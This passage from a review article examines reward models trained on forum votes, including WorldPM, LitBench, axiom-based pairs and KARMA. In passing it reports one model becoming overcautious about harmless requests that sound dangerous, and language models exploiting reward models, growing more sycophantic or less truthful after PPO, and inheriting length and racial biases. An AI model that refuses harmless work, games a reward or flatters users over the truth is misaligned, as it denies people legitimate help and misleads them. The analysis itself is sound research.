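The test doesn't show whether small vote gaps are less reliable. With enough data, random label errors shrink reward gaps but usually don't change how the responses are ranked, and benchmark accuracy depends only on the ranking. A reward model trained on noisy, close votes could therefore match the benchmark accuracy of one trained on clear wins and still give less accurate probabilities, which VPO's soft labels are meant to improve.

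The test also doesn't contradict Stanford's advice to require a twofold lead, because that advice concerns ratios. The test puts scores of 2 and 1 in the same group as scores of 202 and 200, although only the first pair has a twofold lead.

### The case for large preference differences

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pairs with large gaps do make better data. The gap there is the difference between the scores a first reward model gives the two answers, not the difference in votes.

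The argument starts from the fact that most data sets record a single judgement per pair. Suppose that people would choose the first answer with probability $p$, and let $d$ be its lead in reward. Repeated judgements would give an average loss of $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, but training on one judgement in favour of the first answer uses $-\log\sigma(d)$. The difference is

$$(1-p)\,d$$

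which is zero when everyone agrees. Lin and colleagues average the square of this error over the data and split it into two factors, one that depends on $p$ and one that depends on $d$. The first is smallest when $p$ is high and similar across pairs, so they recommend pairs with large and consistent differences.

The split requires $p$ and $d$ to be unrelated, yet the same study estimates $p$ as $\sigma(d)$. With that substitution, the error for a pair becomes $d/(1+e^d)$, which is 0.05 for a lead of 0.1, 0.27 for a lead of 1 and 0.14 for a lead of 3. The nearly tied pair has the smallest error of the three, so the formula gives no reason to discard such pairs.

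The experiments are better evidence. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons that Anthropic had collected from paid workers, then ranked the pairs by the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. They trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest differences and used these models in PPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the preferred answers in the data set.

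| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, filtered pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

These are each model's best results among several cut-offs, so they overstate the method's benefit. Still, filtered data gave better results than a random sample of the same size at nearly every cut-off.

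The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Lin and colleagues' study, filtering improved the language models but hardly changed the reward models' plain accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy in their test of vote gaps. They also sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the Qwen reward model's score difference, which is much closer to the measure Lin and colleagues used. Among pairs where the Qwen model agreed with the votes, only the group with the smallest differences did slightly worse, by about 2 points on PPE-Objective.

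Accuracy can be a poor guide to how a reward model performs in reinforcement learning. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* reports that reward models without the paper's special pre-training stage had competitive accuracy, but the language models trained with them were noticeably worse. Nobody has yet run PPO with reward models trained on small and large vote gaps, so it is still uncertain how much a large gap helps in practice.

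### Scaling from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on all 15 million pairs and tracked each model's loss on 12 test sets during training.

| Type of test | Task | Change in loss with more training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot answers with inserted errors, or polished answers that are incomplete or off topic | Fell as a power law at all three sizes |
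| Objective | Pick the correct answer in coding, maths, knowledge or instruction following | 1.5B: no useful improvement. 7B: fell on some tests, rose on others. 72B: fell on all six |
| Subjective | Match the choices of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Soon levelled off or rose at all three sizes |

The adversarial results are encouraging, because a language model in reinforcement learning will exploit a reward model that gives high scores to polished but wrong answers. The objective results suggest that votes help a network use knowledge it already has. Votes on Stack Exchange often favour the program that works, without explaining why another fails. A network that can recognise the fault can learn to penalise it, while a smaller one may be unable to tell the two programs apart.

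The largest model's loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million training pairs, and its gradients spiked briefly at the same time. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" in which the network found a more general representation of preferences. That explanation is a guess based on the shape of one training curve.

In safety tests, the 72-billion-parameter model remained good at handling harmful requests as training continued, but got worse on harmless ones that sound dangerous. The team thinks it became too cautious.

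### Why subjective tests did not improve

In *WorldPM-72B*, the notes published with the model, the Qwen team suggests that subjective judgements combine many qualities, and that more training improves the match on some and worsens it on others, so the effects cancel out. Poor test labels may also contribute. In one Chatbot Arena example, a user asked whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. The user preferred a false proof that it must, while WorldPM gave the higher score to a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13.

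A third possibility is that people disagree. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models. Their accuracy ranged from 59.0 to 84.1 per cent on a benchmark of mostly correctness-oriented tasks, but only from 60.0 to 68.7 per cent on everyday subjective questions. The study concludes that there is no unified human preference for a model to learn, which challenges the idea behind WorldPM's name.

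Disagreement limits how far the loss can fall. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer in every pair, a perfect model has a loss of 0.61, barely below the 0.69 of a model that guesses. Disagreement could also explain a rising loss, because the loss penalises overconfidence. A model that always scores the majority's answer 3 points higher predicts 95 per cent agreement and has a loss of 0.95. More training could therefore raise the loss without making the model choose worse answers.

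This pattern weakens the case for replacing human raters with votes. WorldPM improves most on tests with checkable answers, but developers can often reward correct code and maths automatically. They need a reward model most for matters of taste, where more votes helped least. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that progress on subjective questions depends more on better methods of collecting and modelling preferences than on more pre-training data.

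### Longer answers and early shortcuts

Length was the easiest thing for WorldPM to learn. The team divided unseen Stack Exchange pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model judged about 82 per cent of the pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57 per cent when the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and rose slowly on the second, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

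These early figures mean that the model chose the longer answer in 82 per cent of the first group and 43 per cent of the second. If the longer answer had won 60 per cent of all pairs, for example, the model would have chosen it about 66 per cent of the time. The model was using length as a shortcut, but it wasn't relying on length alone, since a model that always chose the longer answer would have scored 100 per cent on the first group and 0 per cent on the second.

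In one training pair, the question was whether a planet that keeps one face to its star could have gravity. A one-paragraph answer explaining that everything with mass has gravity got 4 votes, while an answer several times as long, with a digression on the Moon and Pluto, got none. With enough pairs like this one, the network has to learn a better signal than length.

More data and larger networks both weakened the link between answer length and WorldPM's choices, but it remained stronger than the link between length and the votes themselves. Training on Stack Exchange votes does not push the link below the level in those votes. If voters favour long answers because they fill more of the page, as Burghardt and colleagues' results suggest they may, that bias stays in the training target.

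The decline in length bias made some test results look worse. To correct for style, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each test label from the difference in rewards and differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena choices. The correction made little difference for HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labeled under strict quality control. Even with the correction, more training pairs did not improve the subjective results, so style explains only part of the problem.

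The choice of judge matters in the same way. In a best-of-N test, WorldPM selected one of 256 answers that a language model wrote to each prompt. The selected answers became shorter as training progressed. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions ask for concise answers, results improved until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge just picks the best output, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000 pairs, and scores closely followed answer length unless the benchmark corrected for it.

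### Fine-tuning with paid and AI-generated comparisons

Like Askell and colleagues, the team also used training on votes as a first stage before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model with and without WorldPM training on three data sets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). The table averages the published results for the 72-billion-parameter model after correction for style. Each figure is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from starting with WorldPM.

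| Type of test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The benefit shrinks as the number of direct comparisons grows, as in Anthropic's experiments, but it is still visible on objective tests with 800,000. On one coding test, WorldPM raised accuracy from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent with 7,000 comparisons and from 72.2 to 73.5 per cent with 800,000. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less from WorldPM with the smallest data set (2.6 points on objective tests) but more with the largest (1.6 points).

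Most of the improvement came within the first 5 million vote pairs. This is consistent with logarithmic progress, in which each further gain requires a multiple of the data already used.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the votes. WorldPM was trained on 30 billion tokens of Stack Exchange text that the comparison models were not trained on during this stage, and the team reports no control trained on the same text without the labels. Askell and colleagues ran such a control on Reddit and found that text alone gave almost no benefit, but they tested it on summaries and everyday events rather than maths and code.

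The team also tested WorldPM in its own reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on private preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train the language model QwQ-32B with GRPO. Starting from WorldPM raised the score on Qwen's internal coding test from 56.6 to 64.5 and on creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1. Gains on public benchmarks were smaller (2.1 points on Arena Hard and 0.1 on Alpaca Eval). The creative writing result suggests that the votes can help with subjective tasks after fine-tuning, even though more votes alone did not improve results on the subjective tests.

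### WorldPM against later reward models

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, which shares three authors with the WorldPM paper, compares the UltraFeedback version of WorldPM with other reward models in PPO. The figures below are average scores on 20 benchmarks. Skywork-27B is a conventional reward model, and POLAR-7B is the study's own model.

| Language model | Before PPO | Skywork-27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-7B |
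|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

WorldPM beat every older reward model in the comparison on all four language models, although it was also much larger than those reward models. POLAR-7B then beat WorldPM with about a tenth of the parameters and without training on votes. Its pre-training teaches it to recognise whether two answers come from the same language model, and during PPO it scores each new answer by comparing it with a good reference answer.

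Having a reference answer helps considerably. A 7-billion-parameter version with references but without the special pre-training brought InternLM3 to 60.8, slightly above WorldPM's 60.5. When a developer already has a good answer to each training prompt, comparing new answers with it may help as much as training on millions of votes. A conventional reward model like WorldPM can still be used for open-ended prompts that have no such answer.

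Researchers have also begun using vote-trained models as the standard for judging other models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge learned from votes on Reddit stories and then labelled the training pairs for other judges. According to the paper, these labels still contain the first judge's biases. If that judge overvalued long stories, for example, another judge could score better by overvaluing them too.

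## Vote-trained models checked against direct human judgement

Developers train reward models on votes in the hope of predicting how people would judge a text if asked directly. DialogRPT predicted Reddit votes fairly well but hardly predicted how people rated conversations elsewhere. The LitBench benchmark tests whether vote-trained models predict direct judgements of short stories, where readers' taste is the only standard. Rosset and colleagues tested this for question answering, where an answer can also be false or off topic.

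### Story pairs from WritingPrompts

On the subreddit WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise and others reply with short stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, turned the votes on these stories into training pairs and a standard test. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens, then paired stories written for the same prompt. Each pair had to pass three filters:

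1. The winner's lead is at least 25 per cent of its own votes. Against a story with 10 upvotes, the winner needs 14.
2. The winner appeared later than the loser, as in SHP.
3. Winners are not longer than losers overall. Before this step, the winner was longer in 65 per cent of pairs. The team sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until the longer and shorter winners balanced.

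This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. Because of the third filter, always picking the longer story scores about 50 per cent, so a model can't score well on this test just by preferring longer stories. As in SHP, the second filter could teach a model to reward signs of late posting, but the risk is probably smaller here because stories rarely refer to one another the way comments do.

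To check the filters, Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on larger, less filtered sets. With 395,000 pairs and no timestamp rule, accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the timestamp rule but had no length correction, it levelled off at 70 per cent, and the model was strongly biased towards longer stories. The much smaller filtered set did better than either. However, the test pairs passed through the same filters, which favours a model trained on filtered data whether or not the filters improve the labels.

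### Trained models and general judges

Fein and colleagues compared their reward models with general language models that read both stories and chose one.

| Model | Training on story votes | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B with Bradley–Terry loss | Yes | 78% |
| Best model trained to write "A" or "B" | Yes | 78% |
| Model trained to give reasons first | Yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 73% |
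| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 58% |

Training on votes improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama by about 20 points and put it ahead of far larger models. The larger models were general-purpose ones from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. Researchers still use the data. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, includes LitBench pairs in both its training mixture and its tests.

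The general models also had a slightly different task. Fein and colleagues asked them which story was better, while the reward models had learned which one Reddit users upvoted. A general model that disagrees with the votes therefore isn't necessarily wrong about which story is better.

To find out which qualities win votes, the team reduced the difference between two stories to 32 interpretable features. A simple model using only these features predicted 61 per cent of the winners. Self-reflection by the protagonist, references by the story to itself, and witty or darkly humorous dialogue all counted in a story's favour. Sustained first-person narration had the largest weight and counted against it. Fein and colleagues conclude that the votes capture aspects of writing quality. That is plausible for some of the features, but first-person narration is a choice of form, not a fault, so the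 penalty looks more like this community's taste.

### New stories and new judges

Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the stories that their best reward model scored highest and lowest. 46 people in the United States and Britain judged the pairs, with 10 to 13 judges per pair. The judges chose the higher-scoring story 56.4 per cent of the time, according to the conference version of the paper (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 preprint reported 57 per cent, against 41 per cent for the lower-scoring story, and also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

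This result is weak, given that the model chose the two extremes from a large set. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 56.4 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.26. If each prompt supplied one pair, there were 400 to 520 judgements, and the result is two to three standard errors above 50 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because judgements of the same pair aren't independent.

The drop from 78 to 56.4 per cent exaggerates the failure. The first figure measures agreement with vote totals, which combine the preferences of many readers, while the second measures agreement with individual judges, who may disagree with one another. If 65 per cent of judges typically sided with the majority, a model that always identified the majority's choice would score only 65 per cent.

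A further test suggests that machine-written text is part of the problem. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five sets of writing comparisons. Experts labelled four of the sets, and ordinary users labelled the fifth, LM Arena. The researchers also trained a reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, treating each edited version as better than the original. Fein and colleagues later ran their vote-trained model on the same five sets.

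| Test set | Authors of the two texts | Trained on votes | Trained on expert edits | GPT-4o, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style Mimic | Both human | 66.8% | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | Both AI | 53.8% | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| Synthetic Mirror | One human, one AI | 50.2% | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| LAMP-test | Both AI, or one of each | 47.8% | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Both AI, or one of each | 47.2% | 80.6% | 56.2% |

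The vote-trained model matched the expert-trained one on Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts. On three of the other four sets, it was no better than guessing. Fein and colleagues point out that these benchmarks mostly compare edited drafts rather than complete stories. But Style Mimic also consists of short passages, so the format can't fully explain the difference.

Results on Synthetic Mirror need to be interpreted separately. A commercial AI-text detector scored 100 per cent on it, so a model can do well just by recognising AI text and choosing the human text instead. GPT-4o nearly always preferred the AI text, while the vote-trained model showed no overall preference for AI or human text.

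Predicting judgements of writing is difficult for other models too. On the human-annotated pairs in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), reward models averaged 58.2 per cent and general language models 53.9 per cent. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' own study, nine professional writers agreed with the expert-trained reward model 66 per cent of the time. That study compared an AI draft with edited versions of it, so the figure isn't directly comparable with LitBench's 56.4 per cent.

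### Why a votes-only model misjudges ChatGPT

The same shift from human to machine text caused a more serious failure in question answering. Rosset and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter reward model on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. The model gave ChatGPT's answers low scores, although paid raters preferred them to the top-voted human answer by 57 to 43 per cent. It even scored ChatGPT answers written using relevant search results below human answers to a different question.

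Rosset and colleagues blame noisy votes, the unfamiliar style of machine text, and the lack of clearly off-topic answers on Stack Exchange. A simplified reward model shows why the last two matter. Suppose that the reward is a sum of features of the text, each multiplied by a weight $\theta_k$. Training on pairs then uses only the difference between the winner and the loser:

$$r_w-r_l=\sum_k\theta_k\,(x_{w,k}-x_{l,k})$$

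Here $x_{w,k}$ and $x_{l,k}$ are the values of feature $k$ in the two answers. If a feature is the same in both answers of every pair, its term is zero and training can't determine its weight. Nearly all answers on Stack Exchange address the question, so the model doesn't learn from the votes that relevance matters. People wrote the answers, so it doesn't learn how to score fluent machine text either. A real network isn't a simple sum, and its scores for unfamiliar text may depend on accidental resemblances to posts that won or lost.

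Comparing answers within a thread therefore has a cost, because it hides any quality that all the answers share.

### Axioms that generate pairs

Rosset and colleagues filled these gaps using "axioms", their term for rules for which of two answers should win. Most of the added pairs need no new votes because ChatGPT writes one or both answers.

| Axiom | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Usefulness | Answer with more upvotes | Answer to the same question with fewer upvotes |
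| 1. Relevance | Any answer to the question | Answer to a related question |
| 2. Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer using relevant search results | ChatGPT's answer without them |
| 3. Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer, with or without search results | The search-based answer with its facts corrupted |
| 4. Relevant evidence | ChatGPT's answer using relevant passages | ChatGPT's answer using only irrelevant passages |
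| 5. Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two top-voted answers | Another answer with fewer upvotes than either |

For the relevance axiom, the team finds the ten most similar questions, excluding near-copies, and draws losing answers from them in proportion to their votes. In the invented thread about repeated list entries, a popular answer about sorting a list might lose to answer A. The losing answer is well written and well liked, so the model can't identify it by length, style or links and has to check whether it fits the question.

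For the truthfulness axiom, ChatGPT breaks a good answer into claims, makes each one false but believable, and rejoins them into a fluent answer. The thoroughness axiom still depends on votes. In the invented thread, the axiom would combine A and B and rank the result above C, the answer with the highest approval among its readers.

Rosset and colleagues also asked paid raters to check each kind of pair and excluded any kind in which the raters chose the intended winner less than 70 per cent of the time.

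| Intended winner and loser | Raters who chose the winner |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with relevant evidence, ChatGPT with irrelevant evidence | 89.0% |
| ChatGPT, answer to a related question | 85.5% |
| Combined answer, top-voted human answer | 80.3% |
| Top-voted human answer, worst human answer | 79.1% |
| ChatGPT, answer with corrupted facts | 71.9% |
| Top-voted human answer, answer with corrupted facts | 61.0% |
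| ChatGPT with search results, ChatGPT without | 57.4% |

The pair in the last row, which defines the groundedness axiom, fails the 70 per cent rule. ChatGPT's search-based answers could still enter training through other pairs, such as those comparing them with the worst human answer, where raters chose them 88.8 per cent of the time.

The row above it is more troubling, because raters preferred an answer full of deliberate errors to the top-voted human answer in 39 per cent of cases. People who rate answers directly, like those who vote, can favour fluent text over true text.

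### Agreement before and after

The main test used 500 difficult questions that call for research and have no single right answer. ChatGPT, GPT-4, and the smaller open model Vicuna answered them, sometimes with web search. At least three raters judged each pair of answers, and the table shows how often each model's choice between the two matched the majority's.

| Training data | Agreement with raters |
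|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| Upvotes and relevance | 34.2% |
| Upvotes, relevance and groundedness | 56.5% |
| All of these plus truthfulness and relevant evidence | 65.9% |
| All six axioms | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 65.4% |

The model trained on upvotes alone did worse than chance and tended to score the weaker machine answer higher. When the researchers ranked seven kinds of answers by its scores, those from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, usually came near the top and those from GPT-4 near the bottom. Raters preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's in 94 per cent of pairs, but the model's scores matched the raters' choices in only 28 per cent.

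Adding off-topic answers alone didn't help here. The largest gain, 22 points, came when the training data first included ChatGPT's writing. On another test, where the model had to rank the top-voted Stack Exchange answer above answers to related questions, the relevance axiom raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.31 to 0.64, and the other axioms added almost nothing. The two gaps in the votes are evidently separate and need different kinds of training pairs.

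The improvement was much smaller on WebGPT comparisons, a set of 17,622 pairs of machine-written answers with human preferences. The model with all six axioms scored 58.1 per cent, up from 51.1 per cent with upvotes alone, but always choosing the longer answer scored 56.7 per cent. Some of the gain on the main test may therefore come from the model having learned the style of ChatGPT and similar models. Rosset and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on both human and machine answers can overfit to the style and length of the machine answers. The model's small lead over GPT-4 means little, because GPT-4 rated 8.9 per cent of pairs as ties.

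### Votes and expert ratings of the same answers

Votes may also be a poor guide to which human-written answer is correct. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to compare highly upvoted Reddit answers with less upvoted answers to the same questions. The specialists preferred the more upvoted answer 62.4 per cent of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 80 per cent in history and 77 per cent in biology to 50 per cent in physics and 40 per cent in technology. Each field had only five to ten questions, and a single expert judged the technology answers, so the differences between fields could be chance.

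The specialists also disagreed among themselves, which limits how well any signal could predict their choices. But they used different criteria from ordinary raters. In samples of 50 written explanations from each group, specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers from an earlier project 20 times. The crowd workers were more likely to base their choice on conciseness and specific detail. Many forum voters are probably similar to the crowd workers, because they don't know the subject well.

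Votes on Stack Overflow can help errors spread. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a 2018 finding by Meng and colleagues that scores, acceptance marks and reputation misled users into accepting insecure code. *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) accordingly treats votes as a noisy measure of perceived usefulness, not of correctness.

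Stories are different because there is no fact for voters to get wrong. If a developer wants to please readers like those on WritingPrompts, those readers' votes are a close measure of success, apart from the effects of exposure and herding. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that these votes also contain information that is hard to put into words. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one. For WritingPrompts stories, a model limited to written criteria reached about 0.67, while one that also learned directly from the stories and votes reached 0.79. Correcting for misleading features of the data lowered the 0.79 towards 0.73, which is still higher than the result from written criteria alone.

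That extra information may be specific to the people who voted. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria captured everything their models could predict about experts' best-of lists of stories, but only 57 per cent of what the models could predict about crowd ratings. A developer who wants stories that editors would choose may therefore do better with written criteria than with more votes.

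Spangher and colleagues tested whether programs that check correctness could predict which mathematics answer an asker on Stack Exchange accepts. The programs scored at most 0.55, barely above chance, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument scored about 0.65. Correctness can't separate answers when several are right, and the programs may also miss errors, so the low scores don't show that askers accept wrong answers. Still, a reward model trained to predict acceptance could learn a good deal about clear exposition but very little about whether a proof is valid.

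## Reddit karma as a reward in KARMA

Scott and Roberts wanted language models to "read the room", or sense when a conversation calls for humour, sympathy or restraint. In KARMA, named after Reddit's word for the votes that users collect, they trained a reward model on Reddit votes and used it to train six language models with PPO. The models became slightly better at recognising jokes, but after training on ordinary chat prompts all six scored lower on a test of truthfulness.

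### A bar set by the parent comment

The data cover about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts in 14,000 communities. With $E$ for exposure and $q$ for net votes per reader, the 40 per cent rule introduced earlier counts a reply as rewarding if

$$\frac{s_{\text{reply}}}{s_{\text{parent}}}=\frac{E_{\text{reply}}}{E_{\text{parent}}}\times\frac{q_{\text{reply}}}{q_{\text{parent}}}\ \ge\ 0.4$$

Extra traffic to the thread multiplies both exposures equally, so the label stays the same.

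The rule doesn't correct for lateness. If interest in a thread halves every three hours, as assumed earlier, a reply that readers like as much as its parent passes only if it appears within about four hours of the parent. The label also depends on how good the parent is, so the rule rejects decent replies to brilliant comments and accepts dull replies to duller ones.

The rule works worst when scores are low. Reddit scores start at 1, which gives these results:

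| Parent's score | Score the reply needs | Reply's score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 390 | Not rewarding |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Rewarding |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Rewarding |
| −10 | −4 | −3 | Rewarding |

In the third row, only the writers of the parent and the reply have voted, yet the reply counts as a success. In the last row, readers disliked the reply, but less than they disliked its parent. Scott and Roberts describe no minimum score that would exclude such cases. They may be common, since Glenski and Weninger found that most Reddit comments received no votes.

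### The reward model and the training runs

The reward model is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Its input is the original post, the parent comment, some of the other replies and the reply to be scored, formatted as a chat. Scott and Roberts removed the subreddit's name, the posting time and the author. In one training example, a user asks why people with "the library of Alexandria" in their pockets are so uncurious. The rewarding reply blames AI for making distraction easier than learning. Another reply in the input makes almost the same point.

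On unseen comments, the reward model was right 70.8 per cent of the time. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random rewarding comment above a random unrewarding one, was 0.750. The paper doesn't give the share of comments that were rewarding, but the accuracy and the F1 score of 0.717 imply a share between 37 and 66 per cent. Always guessing the more common label would therefore be right at most 66 per cent of the time, so the model had learned something from the text, though perhaps not much.

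Scott and Roberts then ran PPO on each language model twice, with about 100,000 examples per run. One run used prompts from UltraChat, a curated collection of chatbot conversations, and the other used Reddit conversations. The same reward model scored the answers in both runs. In the UltraChat run, Reddit could influence the language model only through the reward.

The settings should have kept the models close to where they started. The reward is a probability, so it can rise by at most 1, and the penalty strength $\beta$ was 0.5. Under the usual PPO objective, the penalty for a KL divergence above 2 would exceed any possible gain in reward. If the reward rose by only 0.2, a divergence above 0.4 would be enough to outweigh the gain. Large effects would therefore be unexpected and need an explanation.

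### Humour and sentiment

The humour test, *ColBERT* (2020), contains 100,000 humorous and 100,000 non-humorous texts, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the sentiment test, the task is to identify the emotional tone of a text.

| Model | Humour: before | Chat prompts | Reddit prompts | Sentiment: before | Chat prompts | Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | 0.584 | 0.620 | 0.608 |
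| Falcon 7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | 0.629 | 0.634 | 0.626 |
| Llama 8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.532 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.298 | 0.306 | 0.292 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.376 | 0.429 | 0.373 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.368 | 0.384 | 0.368 |

Humour scores rose in all twelve runs, and Scott and Roberts report that the gains are statistically significant, but they are very small. All six models scored around chance before training, and the best of them was only 3.5 points above chance afterwards. The smallest Pythia model improved from slightly below chance to exactly chance.

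The test may also favour a reward from Reddit. According to *Revealing the impact of synthetic native samples and multi-tasking strategies* (2024), the test's jokes come from two subreddits, r/jokes and r/cleanjokes, and many of its other texts are news headlines. A model could gain a point or two by becoming more familiar with Reddit's style. The larger gains with Reddit prompts fit this explanation, but they also fit Scott and Roberts's preferred explanation that votes teach social understanding.

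Sentiment scores rose for five of the six models with chat prompts but for only one with Reddit prompts. Scott and Roberts suggest that the chat data resembles the sentiment test more closely. If so, part of the improvement comes from the prompts rather than the votes.

In *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, Scott and Roberts (2026) had already reported better humour and comparable reasoning from the same approach. Oddly, they write in the KARMA paper that this earlier work included no empirical evaluation.

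### Toxicity and sycophancy

Angry or flattering comments can win votes, so a reward trained on votes might make a language model more toxic or more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users even when they are wrong. Lower scores are better on both tests below.

| Model | Toxicity: before | Chat prompts | Reddit prompts | Sycophancy: before | Chat prompts | Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
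| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.182 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.210 |
| Llama 8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.998 | 1.011 | 1.103 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | 0.001 | −0.011 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −0.002 | −0.012 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −0.003 | −0.010 | 0.002 |

With chat prompts, toxicity fell for every model except Llama, where it hardly changed. This is good evidence that a reward model trained on Reddit votes doesn't have to make language models more toxic. Scott and Roberts attribute the increases in the last toxicity column to direct exposure to Reddit text. That explanation fits the Falcon and Llama models, but all three Pythia models became less toxic with Reddit prompts, and the two smaller ones improved more than they did with chat prompts.

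The sycophancy results are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't explain the scale. The scores include values above 1 and below 0, so they can't be simple proportions. The Pythia models stayed close to zero throughout. The two Falcon models became much less sycophantic, especially with Reddit prompts, perhaps because Reddit users often reward disagreement. Llama became more sycophantic with Reddit prompts. The overall reduction with chat prompts was not statistically significant.

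Scott and Roberts suspect that Llama behaved differently because the reward model is itself a small Llama, which could make its scores easier to exploit. They left the 1-billion-parameter Llama out of the experiment for this reason. The idea is untested because the comparison includes only one Llama model.

Scott and Roberts also measured stereotyping with CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model gives to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Scores moved towards the anti-stereotypical sentences for all six models with chat prompts, but racial bias didn't improve consistently. Since the reward model was the only source of Reddit influence in those runs, they conclude that it had probably passed on some racial bias from the votes.

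### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice exam questions. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | TruthfulQA: before | Chat prompts | Reddit prompts | MMLU: before | Chat prompts | Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 | 0.393 | 0.391 | 0.369 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.623 |
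| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 | 0.541 | 0.537 | 0.532 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.195 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.243 |

With chat prompts, TruthfulQA scores fell for all six models. With Reddit prompts, they fell for three models and rose for all three Pythia models. Scott and Roberts nevertheless state in their abstract that KARMA lowered factuality in every condition.

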